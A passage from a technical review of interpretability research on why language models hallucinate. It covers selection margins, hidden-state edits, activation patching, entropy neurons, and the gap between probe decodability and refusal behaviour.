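Let $h$ be the final hidden state after normalization, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the vectors in the unembedding matrix for the correct token and its strongest rival. The selection margin is the difference between their logits:

$$m = w_a \cdot h - w_b \cdot h$$

A negative margin means that the rival wins. Ruscio and Thompson split the margin using $\bar h$, the average final state over many prompts:

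$$m = (w_a - w_b)\cdot \bar h + (w_a - w_b)\cdot (h - \bar h)$$

The first term is the baseline advantage that one token has over the other, whatever the question. The second is what this particular question contributes. For example, if a question about Australia's capital contributes 1.5 toward Canberra, but Sydney has a baseline advantage of 2, the margin is −0.5 and the model answers Sydney.

In the first eight models, the baseline favored the rival in 67 to 82 percent of errors, and its correlation with token frequency was between 0.50 and 0.57. The pattern was somewhat weaker but persisted when the average state came from encyclopedia text instead of the test questions. Some of this is expected, because the rival is by definition the token that scored higher, and common tokens score higher more often.

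In the Qwen3 models, removing the frequency direction from the final state recovered only about 1 percent of the correct tokens, while removing a random direction recovered 1.5 to 2.7 percent. If frequency alone caused the errors, removing its influence should have fixed many of them. Frequency may favor the wrong token, but the correct token usually has too little support to be chosen even without that influence.

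### Raising the right answer's score

Ruscio and Thompson tested this by editing the final state. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be vectors of length 1 that point in the same directions as $w_a$ and $w_b$. The support for the correct token is $s_a = u_a \cdot h$, and the edit raises or lowers it to a target $T$, the median support among questions the model got right:

$$h' = h + (T - s_a)\,u_a$$

The two directions usually overlap, so the edit also changes the rival's support:

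$$s_b' = s_b + (T - s_a)(u_a \cdot u_b)$$

Suppose the original token vectors have length 1, so support equals the logit, and the overlap is 0.3. Raising the correct token's logit from 12 to 14 adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to the rival's. A rival at 13 moves to 13.6 and loses, while a rival at 14 moves to 14.6 and still wins. Most of the edit's failures are like the second case, and the geometry alone explains them. In the Qwen3 models, a version of this calculation predicted which errors the edit could not fix, with no false alarms and at most ten misses per model.

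The next table gives the share of errors in which the edit put the correct token first. The last two columns compare errors the logit lens could read with errors it could not, paired by initial margin.

| Model | All errors | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 75% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 80% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 92% | 87% | 97% |
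| Qwen2.5-3B | 91% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 91% | 85% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 77% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 87% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47% | 31% | 43% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57% | 32% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 50% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 49% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 78% | 86% |

A push of the same size in a random direction recovered less than 1 percent of the errors, so the direction matters. In the first eight models, setting the rival token's support to its typical level among correct answers recovered only 3 to 8 percent. Often the correct token still had less support than the weakened rival, or a third token had the most.

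These high recovery rates are not evidence that the models knew the answers. The researcher has to know the correct token in advance to make the edit, and pushing hard enough toward any token will eventually put it first. The recovery rate also depends on the target level of support. In Llama-3.2-1B, the edit recovered 32 percent of errors when the target was the 25th percentile of support among correct answers, 83 percent at the median and 97 percent at the 75th percentile.

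Recovery worked less well on readable errors than on unreadable ones in all 13 models, although the difference was statistically clear in only eight. This also suggests that recovery does not reveal hidden knowledge, because if it did, it should work better when the answer is readable. Part of the reason for the difference is that readable answers already had more support, so the edit raised them less to reach the same target. In the Qwen3 models, readable errors were also more likely to have a competing answer too strong for the edit to overcome.

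### The same fact in two wordings

A model that fails on one wording of a question may succeed on another. Ruscio and Thompson found such pairs and used activation patching to copy activations at the last position from the successful run into the failing one. They copied the outputs of either the feed-forward networks or the attention heads in the last quarter of the layers. As a control, they also copied activations from a successful run about a different fact.

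In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of errors recovered with the same fact, and the second is the share recovered with a different fact. The last two columns use only the same fact. One replaces every component in the last quarter, and the other replaces the same number of components chosen at random from all depths.

| Model | Pairs | Late feed-forward | Late attention | All late | Random depths |
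|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 64% / 9% | 24% / 22% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28 | 50% / 4% | 46% / 32% | 75% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 | 61% / 10% | 35% / 35% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22 | 59% / 5% | 32% / 23% | 68% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 56% / 0% | 56% / 11% | 83% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25 | 84% / 0% | 64% / 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 90% / 0% | 45% / 0% | 90% | 80% |
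| Mistral-7B | 34 | 62% / 6% | 35% / 32% | 65% | 56% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60 | 75% / 32% | 37% / 22% | 83% | 67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60 | 58% / 12% | 33% / 22% | 72% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | 65% / 7% | 45% / 15% | 87% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 57% / 2% | 32% / 23% | 58% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60 | 58% / 0% | 57% / 15% | 83% | 52% |

The feed-forward networks supported the correct answer in every model, while same-fact attention had a statistically clear advantage in only four. Jiang and colleagues also found that late feed-forward networks were important in errors of this kind because they pushed the hidden state toward the wrong token.

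The experiment doesn't show that these errors arise in the last quarter of the network. Only one of the first eight models showed a clear advantage for replacing all late components over replacing components at random depths. The layer where the logit lens read the answer most strongly also didn't do clearly better than another layer from the same range.

The weak results with a different fact are also to be expected, because that run supports a different answer. But the successful wording shows that the model has stored the fact, and the patching shows that the failing run lacks support that the successful run provides. This fits incomplete retrieval better than a fully retrieved answer that is then blocked at the output.

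Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the readable trace of the answer affects the output. In 60 readable errors per model, they removed the direction for the correct token at the layer where the logit lens read it most strongly. This lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits in the first eight models, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The trace therefore seems to count toward the answer. However, removing it should lower the final score unless later layers compensate, because the residual stream is a running sum and the removed direction is closely related to the one that the final readout uses for that token.

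### A correct first token and a wrong answer

The edits change only the first token, after which the model continues on its own. Most full answers stay wrong. These are the results for the Qwen3 models, as shares of the original first-token errors:

| Model | First token correct after edit | Full answer correct | Full answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47% | 21% | 79% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56% | 22% | 78% |
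| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 34% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 30% | 70% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 37% | 63% |

The edit does help. Without it, models that had to start with a content token gave the correct full answer only 1.5 to 5 percent of the time. Many answers are still wrong with the edit, partly because different names can begin with the same token. If the answer is San Diego, the edit may produce "San" and the model may continue with "Jose".

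Subtracting Qwen3-14B's 37 percent rate from its 85 percent rate does not give the share of answers that went wrong after a correct start, because some correct answers come from outside the 85 percent. A model can miss the expected first token and still give an accepted alternative name.

### An error in the first version

In an earlier version, *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (March 2026), Ruscio and Thompson argued that models reliably detect questions they should not answer, but that this detection does not reach the output. They had extracted the final hidden state incorrectly, normalizing it twice. In the Qwen3 models, states extracted this way reproduced the model's top token at most 34 percent of the time, and almost never in the 8B model. Correctly extracted states reproduced it 98 to 100 percent of the time.

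The October 2026 version fixes the extraction and now studies how a competing token outranks the correct one. It makes no general claim that models detect their own ignorance. The original claims should therefore not count as evidence.

The first version also reported that uncertain inputs had two to three times the intrinsic dimension of factual ones, but its main table of language models gives ratios of only 1.3 to 1.6. In another experiment, a probe triggered a refusal whenever it classified a question as uncertain, which raised refusals from zero to at least 99.75 percent. The probe could therefore identify the uncertain questions in that dataset, but this doesn't show that the model had a working uncertainty signal of its own, because the factual questions were deliberately easy and the others included false premises and missing context.

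### Neurons that change confidence without changing the answer

Some components affect how confident an answer looks, mostly without changing the answer itself. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a small group of neurons in the last layer that they called entropy neurons. These neurons, which are individual units inside a feed-forward network, have large weights but little direct effect on any token's logit.

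These neurons act through the final normalization. They write mainly to directions that have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. This makes the hidden state longer, so the normalization shrinks everything else. Suppose that the part of the state that the readout uses has length 3, and a neuron adds a part of length 4 in one of these directions, at a right angle to the first. The total length is then $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and after rescaling to length 1, the useful part has length 0.6 instead of 1. A gap of 2 logits between two tokens becomes 1.2, so the same token still leads, but its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.77.

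Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The normalization accounted for about 80 percent of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small acted as a hedge, slightly increasing the model's loss on correct predictions and reducing it on confident wrong ones. When the input repeated an earlier passage, holding this neuron at its earlier average activation reduced output entropy by up to 70 percent.

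*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, by Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), tested the mechanism by replacing the normalization in GPT-2 with a fixed scaling. After this change, disabling the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium had no effect. The replacement also lowered the average entropy of the model's output from 2.86 to 2.53 and raised its calibration error from about 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of these neurons' function explains only part of the added overconfidence.

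Entropy neurons help explain why token probability is an imperfect reliability signal. Two hidden states can favor the same token for the same reasons and still yield different probabilities, because one has a larger component in directions that the readout does not use. This may also be why Liang and colleagues could predict correctness from those directions.

Rescaling alone cannot put the wrong token ahead of the right one, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the size of the selection margin but not its sign. Entropy neurons may do more than rescale, however. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that disabling them, more often than disabling random neurons, changed whether a model relied on the supplied context or on its memory.

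A second group, token frequency neurons, can influence the choice directly. They move the output toward or away from the token frequencies in the training data, which models tend to fall back on when uncertain. This resembles the frequency-linked baseline in the selection margin, but no experiment has connected the two. Stolfo and colleagues studied ordinary next-token prediction and left question answering to later work, so it is unknown whether faulty confidence neurons contribute to fabrication. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found almost the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, so changes to these neurons probably don't explain overconfidence in instruction-tuned models.

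### Does decodable mean known, or used?

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* that a model can encode the right answer and fail to use it. Their prompts assign values to labels, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, add filler text, and ask for one of the values. With 256 filler tokens, a probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B recovered the correct value in 74 percent of the cases where the model named the wrong one, compared with about 2 percent expected by chance. With 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the correct assignment near the question raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

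The repetition shows that the model can do the task when the information is close. But it supplies the information again, so it doesn't show that the original copy reached the last layer intact and was lost at the readout.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) illustrate a subtler problem with the probe result in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the correct answer is A or B with equal probability. The model's logit for A is always 0, and its logit for B is −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model therefore always answers A, and is wrong whenever the answer is B. A perfect probe on the hidden state would find the right answer in every error, but the information also reaches the logits, so checking whether B's logit was −1 or −2 would work just as well.

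A fairer test compares a decoder that reads the final hidden state with one that reads the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on Pythia-1.4B, using a similar task with six assignments. On 193 errors the model made at the end of training, neither decoder had a detectable advantage. The hidden-state decoder was right 14 percent of the time and the logit decoder 18 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing among the six values. With decoders this weak, the test could easily miss a real difference.

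Those decoders had only 20 training examples per answer and were tested on new wording. In a separate set of trials from the same point in training, a probe found the correct value in 225 of 272 errors, or 83 percent. That probe's layer was chosen because it performed best, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a probe's high score on a familiar template may be a poor predictor of how well it would do on a new one.

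They also changed the model's answer by pushing its hidden state toward a chosen value. Late in training, pushing toward the value that the probe decoded raised accuracy on all trials from 32 to 75 percent. Unlike Ruscio and Thompson's edit, this does not require knowing the correct answer, so the decoded information was useful here. Earlier in training, at step 8,000, pushing toward the correct value fixed 239 of 298 errors, while pushing toward the probe's value fixed only 56. Editing the hidden state can therefore easily make the model give the correct answer at a stage of training when a probe cannot yet reliably decode it.

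*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions about cause and effect, sets a stricter standard for saying that a hidden state encodes an answer. A linear decoder must recover the correct answer, and it must recover the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the causal direction. Control decoders must stay at chance. These conditions rule out a decoder that only responds to the wording, but an intervention is still needed to show that the model uses the information.

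A prompt can reverse a causal relation but can't change a fact stored in the model's weights. For factual questions, the nearest equivalent would be to swap in a subject with a different answer and check whether the decoded answer changes to match. Ruscio and Thompson's decoys address part of this concern because a probe can't pass by recognizing only the type of answer, but it could still be responding to a learned association instead of truth.

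Sometimes the correct answer is visible in the output probabilities. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* adds up the probabilities of tokens that begin the same answer in different ways. Across Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the correct answer had substantial probability in 16 to 47 percent of the instruction-tuned models' hallucinations, and this share rose with model size. Detecting such errors does not require a probe of the middle layers, because repeated sampling would often produce the correct answer as well as the wrong one. Errors are harder for a reliability signal to detect when the correct answer is readable inside the model but has almost no probability at the output. Studies could show how common these cases are by reporting the correct answer's output probability separately for errors where that answer is readable inside the model and errors where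 it is not.

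## What makes a model answer when it should decline?

A model that has no correct answer to give can avoid an error by declining. Chat models learn to decline during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They often decline questions about people who don't exist, but they invent facts about real people.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Gemma 2 models for a signal that a name is familiar. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a dictionary of thousands:

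$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Most of the activations $a_j$ are zero. The directions $d_j$, usually called features, often match something a person can recognize. Researchers can strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the hidden state.

The names belonged to basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, features separated known from unknown names best around layer 9. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to "Michael Joordan". Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

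Ferrando and colleagues then asked the 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them. When they altered the weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, refusals dropped sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a fictional player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The vectors added to strengthen the features were large, about twice the length of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama.

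The same features affect recall. In Gemma, the attention heads that extract facts about a subject attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too.

A known-name feature doesn't indicate whether the model has the particular fact a user wants. A name counts as known if the model gets two facts about it right, and the model may still lack the one the user asks for.

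### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer when it should decline. They replaced the model's feed-forward networks with a more readable substitute and mapped which features activated or inhibited others.

In their account, the model tends to decline by default because features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features. Unfamiliar names add to this tendency, while features for known names and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features. When asked which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and declined. When the question named Michael Jordan instead, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the model answered basketball.

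The misfire came when they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. On their account, this happened in four steps:

1. The chat format activated the "can't answer" features, as it does for any question.
2. Karpathy's name activated several of the known-name and known-answer features that Jordan's had activated, though more weakly.
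3. Those features inhibited the "can't answer" group enough to prevent a refusal.
4. The model then had to produce some title, and Karpathy's association with deep learning favored a well-known paper in that field.

This mechanism fails because it doesn't take into account whether the model knows the fact in question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chat format adds 5 toward declining, and familiarity subtracts 8 for Jordan, 6 for Karpathy and nothing for Batkin. The model declines only if the total is positive, so it declines to answer about Batkin (+5) but answers about Jordan (−3) and Karpathy (−1).

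Interventions supported the account. Strongly inhibiting the known-name and known-answer features eventually made the model decline to answer the question about Karpathy. Strengthening the known-answer features made it invent a paper and attribute it to Josh Batson, a less famous researcher it had declined to answer about.

These are case studies, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit they found is incomplete. The general idea still fits the results of Cheang and colleagues, whose refusal training worked on unfamiliar subjects but hardly carried over to associated errors.

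### Is declining the default in every model?

Kazei found nearly the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". It declined only 37 percent of those questions that it failed to answer correctly, compared with 97.5 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. A dictionary of 32,768 features contained one that produced the opening words of a refusal, but none that marked fabrications. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default, and that post-training probably determines which default a model has. The refusal rates support this conclusion better than the dictionary does, because the dictionary accounted for only half of the variation in the hidden states and could have missed a feature.

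Kazei also pushed Qwen's hidden state toward refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. With a push slightly smaller than the state's own length, 97 percent of the new responses opened like a refusal, but only 30 percent were full refusals. The others went on to give an answer. Measuring only the first word can therefore greatly overstate how well steering works. Gemma 2 2B behaved similarly, fully refusing 30 to 40 percent of the time after moderate pushes toward refusal and 3 to 20 percent of the time after pushes in random directions.

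Pushing in the opposite direction turned 77 percent of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers, so Qwen had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly. It left 93 percent of correct answers intact.

### A probe at 97 percent and a model at 24 percent

A 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to show a much larger failure to use internal information. It used all 3,369 questions in SelfAware, about 30 percent of which have no definite answer. A linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 97.4 percent, but the model declined to answer only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions.

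The full counts are less straightforward:

| Questions | Answered | Declined | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |

Llama declined answerable questions slightly more often than unanswerable ones. This is less surprising given how SelfAware labels questions. It calls a question answerable if an answer exists, whether or not Llama knows it, so many of the 641 refusals may have been appropriate. The unanswerable set includes matters of opinion and hypothetical questions, which a model can reasonably discuss without inventing anything, so the 780 answers are not all fabrications.

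The experiment had few controls. A 3-billion-parameter model judged which responses were refusals, and a person checked only 15 of its labels. The experiment did not test a classifier that saw only the words of the question, and it did not intervene on the hidden states. The unanswerable questions that Llama answered also lay slightly further toward the unanswerable end of the internal scale than the ones it declined, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the signal drove refusals.

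*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in medical triage, identifying patients who need urgent care. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separated 144 hazardous cases from 256 harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's replies flagged 65 of the hazardous cases, or 45 percent. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but an AUROC and a detection rate are not on the same scale. Scoring the replies with a better keyword rule also raised the detection rate to 73 percent.

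The probe may have found something other than danger. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A rule that flags every physician-written case would catch 91.7 percent of the hazards and 26.6 percent of the harmless cases, for an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + 0.917 - 0.266}{2} \approx 0.83$$

The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, where we would expect it to depend heavily on vocabulary.

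Basu and colleagues tried four ways of steering models toward detecting the hazards. The best corrected 19 of Qwen's 79 misses but turned 4 of its 65 correct detections into misses. They take this as evidence that current methods cannot turn internal knowledge into correct output. But if the probe mostly detects writing style, the model may contain much less of that knowledge than the probe's score suggests.

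### Unused information or question style?

Both gaps allow two readings. The model may have information about what it cannot answer and fail to use it, or the probe may detect a style of question that the model never treats as a reason to decline. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with the control that the SelfAware experiment lacked. Wagner also used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. Both kinds of question in CREPE come from the same forum, so they differ much less in style. These are the AUROCs for separating the questions a model should answer from the others:

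| Information used | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Style explains most of the probe's success on SelfAware. On CREPE, however, predictions from the hidden states still scored at least 0.10 higher than predictions from the words, and the models' confidence was close to useless. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound scored at most 0.67.

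In another test, Wagner kept the wording fixed and changed only the name. For questions about capitals, internal features of Gemma 2 2B separated known from unknown cases with an AUROC of 0.978, compared with 0.552 for output uncertainty. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.802, compared with 0.522. Differences in style cannot explain these results, which are consistent with the familiarity features that Ferrando and colleagues found.

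The two readings may therefore be right about different questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that signals of missing information transfer well between datasets where the question or passage leaves something out. It did not settle whether questions that nobody can answer share the same signal, because controlling for vocabulary shrank the apparent difference.

The CREPE signal is useful even though the models don't act on it. Llama never challenged a false assumption when asked normally. When instructed to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74 percent of them, but also 57 percent of sound questions. Wagner then gave that instruction only for the 35 percent of questions that the probe scored as most likely to rest on a false assumption, and Llama challenged 42 percent of false assumptions and 14 percent of sound questions. If a quarter of all questions rest on a false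 assumption, as in CREPE, the share of justified challenges would rise from about 30 to 50 percent. Choosing the same number of questions at random did not help. So the probe added information that the instruction alone did not bring out, although only about half of Llama's explicit challenges identified the actual mistake.

### Which interventions can tell them apart?

Making a model decline more often does not by itself show that it has unused information. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) studied questions about a supplied passage in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed the difference between the average hidden states for unanswerable and answerable questions at many layers and positions, and kept the direction that most increased refusals. Adding it strongly enough made the models decline in 96 percent of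 cases. This result partly follows from how they selected the direction, because they chose it for making the first token of "unanswerable" more likely, and the prompt told the models to use that word.

Removing the direction pushed the models to answer even when the passage was insufficient, so they seem to use something along it. The direction also held up better on new datasets, where the share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by 7.4 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for an ordinary classifier. The classifier had probably learned patterns specific to its training data, as the style reading predicts.

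A better test is whether an intervention increases refusals selectively. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer ($C$) with the highest among tokens that begin a refusal ($A$):

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in C} z_t - \max_{t \in A} z_t$$

A positive margin means the model is set to answer. Across ten models and three datasets, the margin was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. A small set of attention heads and feed-forward networks, typically about 5 percent of the total, influences the margin. The proposed explanation is that some of these build up a commitment to answer in earlier layers, while others in later layers push too weakly toward declining.

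Their own ablations don't fit this account well. If the first group builds commitment to answering, removing it should produce refusals. Instead, 31.7 percent of decisions flipped from declining to answering, and only 3.4 percent flipped the other way. The selection method explains this, because it picks components that raise the margin more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whatever their overall effect on the margin. These components seem to help distinguish the two kinds of question. Amplifying the second group up to threefold increased refusals of both kinds. Answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but refusals of answerable ones rose from 32.0 to 41.5 percent.

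A small classifier that takes the contribution of each selected component as input provides better evidence of unused information. Its decisions about whether to answer were correct 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for the sign of the models' own margin and about 69 percent for a classifier given random components. So the components carry information that is lost when the model adds up their contributions. However, the main comparisons don't include a classifier based on the question's words, so the style of the questions could account for some of the gain.

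Even selective steering toward refusal may not improve recall. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), it raised refusals on uncertain errors by 18 to 44 percentage points in three models, compared with 1 to 9 points for random directions. It corrected only 3 to 11 percent of the errors for which a model had the knowledge, about as many as a random direction did.

The most direct way to separate the two interpretations is to delete the features the probe uses and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this on a task about judging facts true or false. Deleting features that influenced both the probe and the model's output often flipped the output, while deleting features that only the probe used changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behavior. If the SelfAware probe relies on features of the second kind, its 97.4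 percent is not evidence that Llama fails to use an internal signal of uncertainty.

A single deletion can also mislead in the opposite way, because the same information may survive elsewhere in the hidden state. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe after each deletion until no new probe beats chance, and comparing the effect with that of deleting random directions. CREPE would suit this test because its questions are similar in style. But Llama challenged false assumptions there only when given an instruction, so the test would have to measure whether deletion makes those challenges less selective.

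## When does a fabrication become fixed as the text is generated?

Once a model has started an answer instead of declining, every token it writes joins the text from which it predicts the next one. A guess therefore works as evidence a moment later. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" 20 times. Three completions were right (Naypyidaw) and 17 were wrong. If the wrong name was always Yangon, the choice of name had an entropy of

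$$-(0.15\ln 0.15 + 0.85\ln 0.85) \approx 0.42 \text{ nats}$$

One completion that began with Yangon continued with "It is the largest city in Myanmar". That sentence is true and easy to predict once the text is about Yangon, so the model's uncertainty has fallen even though the answer is still wrong.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports the same pattern more generally, with entropy near zero at most tokens and rising sharply at a few. In short answers from instruction-tuned models, the deciding token is the first. What a detector finds therefore depends on where it starts sampling. Ten samples from the start of the Myanmar answer would probably show the model's uncertainty, but ten samples that start after "Yangon" would nearly all be about Yangon.

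### One prompt with two outcomes

Akarlar compared right and wrong completions of the same prompt, so that differences between prompts would not affect the comparison. Some of the 61 prompts asked for simple facts, while others contained false premises ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,") or invented subjects such as the Krasnov Effect. The model completed each prompt 20 times at temperature 0.7, and a keyword search sorted the completions into right, wrong and neither. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong.

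Correct and incorrect runs had identical output distributions before the first generated token, and in 23 of 25 prompts they differed clearly immediately after it. Akarlar concludes that the model commits to an error at the first token. But runs diverge whenever sampling picks different words, as with G12C and G12D, so two correct answers with different first words would diverge just as early. In the Amazon example, the correct and incorrect completions both begin with "it", so those two runs were still identical after one token.

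Akarlar tested this more directly with activation patching. At the first generated token, Akarlar replaced one run's hidden state at a single layer with the state from another run of the same prompt, then let the model continue. Each setting had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. A state from a wrong run made a right run go wrong in up to 87.5 percent of trials (21, at layer 20). A state from a right run corrected a wrong run in at most 33.3 percent (8, at layer 24). Sampling the prompts again without patching gave a right answer 10.4 percent of the time, and patching in a right run's state from a different prompt did so 12.5 percent of the time.

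Akarlar interprets the gap between 87.5 and 33.3 percent as evidence that errors are easy to enter and hard to leave. However, the controls cover only the repairs. If fresh samples were right only 10.4 percent of the time, the rest were wrong or unclassifiable, so a disturbance that merely returned a right run to those odds would usually make it go wrong, without any special pull toward error. The study has no control that patches right runs with states from other right runs, which would show how much damage the disturbance does by itself.

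Each figure is also the highest among 28 layers. Averaged over the layers, patching corrupted 68.5 percent of right runs and repaired 16.0 percent of wrong ones. If every layer had those true rates and the trials were independent, the best layer would match or beat each reported peak more than half the time. The results are noisy even for a single setting. For layer 20 at the first token, the paper gives repair rates of 12.5, 20.8, 29.2 and 33.3 percent in different places, and corruption rates of 87.5 percent in one sweep and 58.3 percent in another.

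Akarlar also trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each prompt, before any output, to predict the share of wrong completions. Across the 61 prompts, the predicted and actual shares had a correlation of 0.776 at layer 15. Most of this correlation came from differences between types of prompt. Within each type, the correlation was −0.05 for invented subjects, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for simple facts, none statistically significant. The probe therefore seems to detect mainly the type of prompt.

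A low share of wrong completions doesn't always mean that the model did well. The group with the lowest share, 7 percent, appears to consist of six prompts about US presidents. Of their 120 completions, 2 were right, 9 were wrong, and the keyword search could not classify the other 109.

The study tested one small model and patched only eight prompts, so it supports a narrow conclusion. This model reaches both right and wrong answers from the same prompt, and a matching state from a right run may help more than a mismatched one (p = 0.056). Akarlar recommends a follow-up with at least 100 trials per setting and layers chosen in advance.

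### What would make an error an attractor?

Akarlar calls the wrong answer an attractor, a term from the study of dynamical systems for a state that a system returns to after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it, like the inside of the bowl. A researcher could demonstrate an attractor by disturbing wrong runs by increasing amounts and showing that they return to the same answer until the disturbance exceeds some size.

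Akarlar found that repairs rose from 12.5 to 33.3 percent as the patch grew from one token to four, and interprets this as an escape from a deep basin. But corruption also rose, from 58.3 to 75.0 percent, so longer patches had more effect in both directions. An error may also be stable simply because the wrong word stays in the text and every later prediction depends on it.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, also describe basins, but theirs concern how a hidden state moves through the layers, while Akarlar's concern how an answer develops from token to token. They average the hidden states for 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "The" or "Hello", to get a reference state $\mu^{(\ell)}$ at each layer. A hallucination basin is a ball of radius $r$ around that state. By definition, a state that enters the ball stays inside at later layers, and the output there no longer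 depends on the prompt.

Their central theorem assumes that each layer $f_\ell$ pulls every state in the ball toward the center:

$$\lVert f_\ell(h) - \mu^{(\ell+1)} \rVert \le \alpha\, \lVert h - \mu^{(\ell)} \rVert, \qquad \alpha < 1$$

After $k$ such layers, the distance is at most $\alpha^k r$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, ten layers shrink it to 11 percent of $r$. The theorem is sound, but it proves only that states cannot escape if every layer pulls them inward. A second theorem tries to derive that pull from nearly uniform attention, and arrives at

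$$\alpha = L_{\text{norm}}\,(1 + L_{\text{attention}} + L_{\text{feed-forward}})$$

The three constants limit how much each operation can stretch the distance between two states. An $L_{\text{norm}}$ below 1 is not enough to keep $\alpha$ below 1, although Cherukuri and Varshney argue that it is. If the constants are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, for example, $\alpha$ is 1.8 and the states can move apart. In their proof, Cherukuri and Varshney also normalize the residual stream after every layer, whereas Llama and Qwen models normalize only the input to each component.

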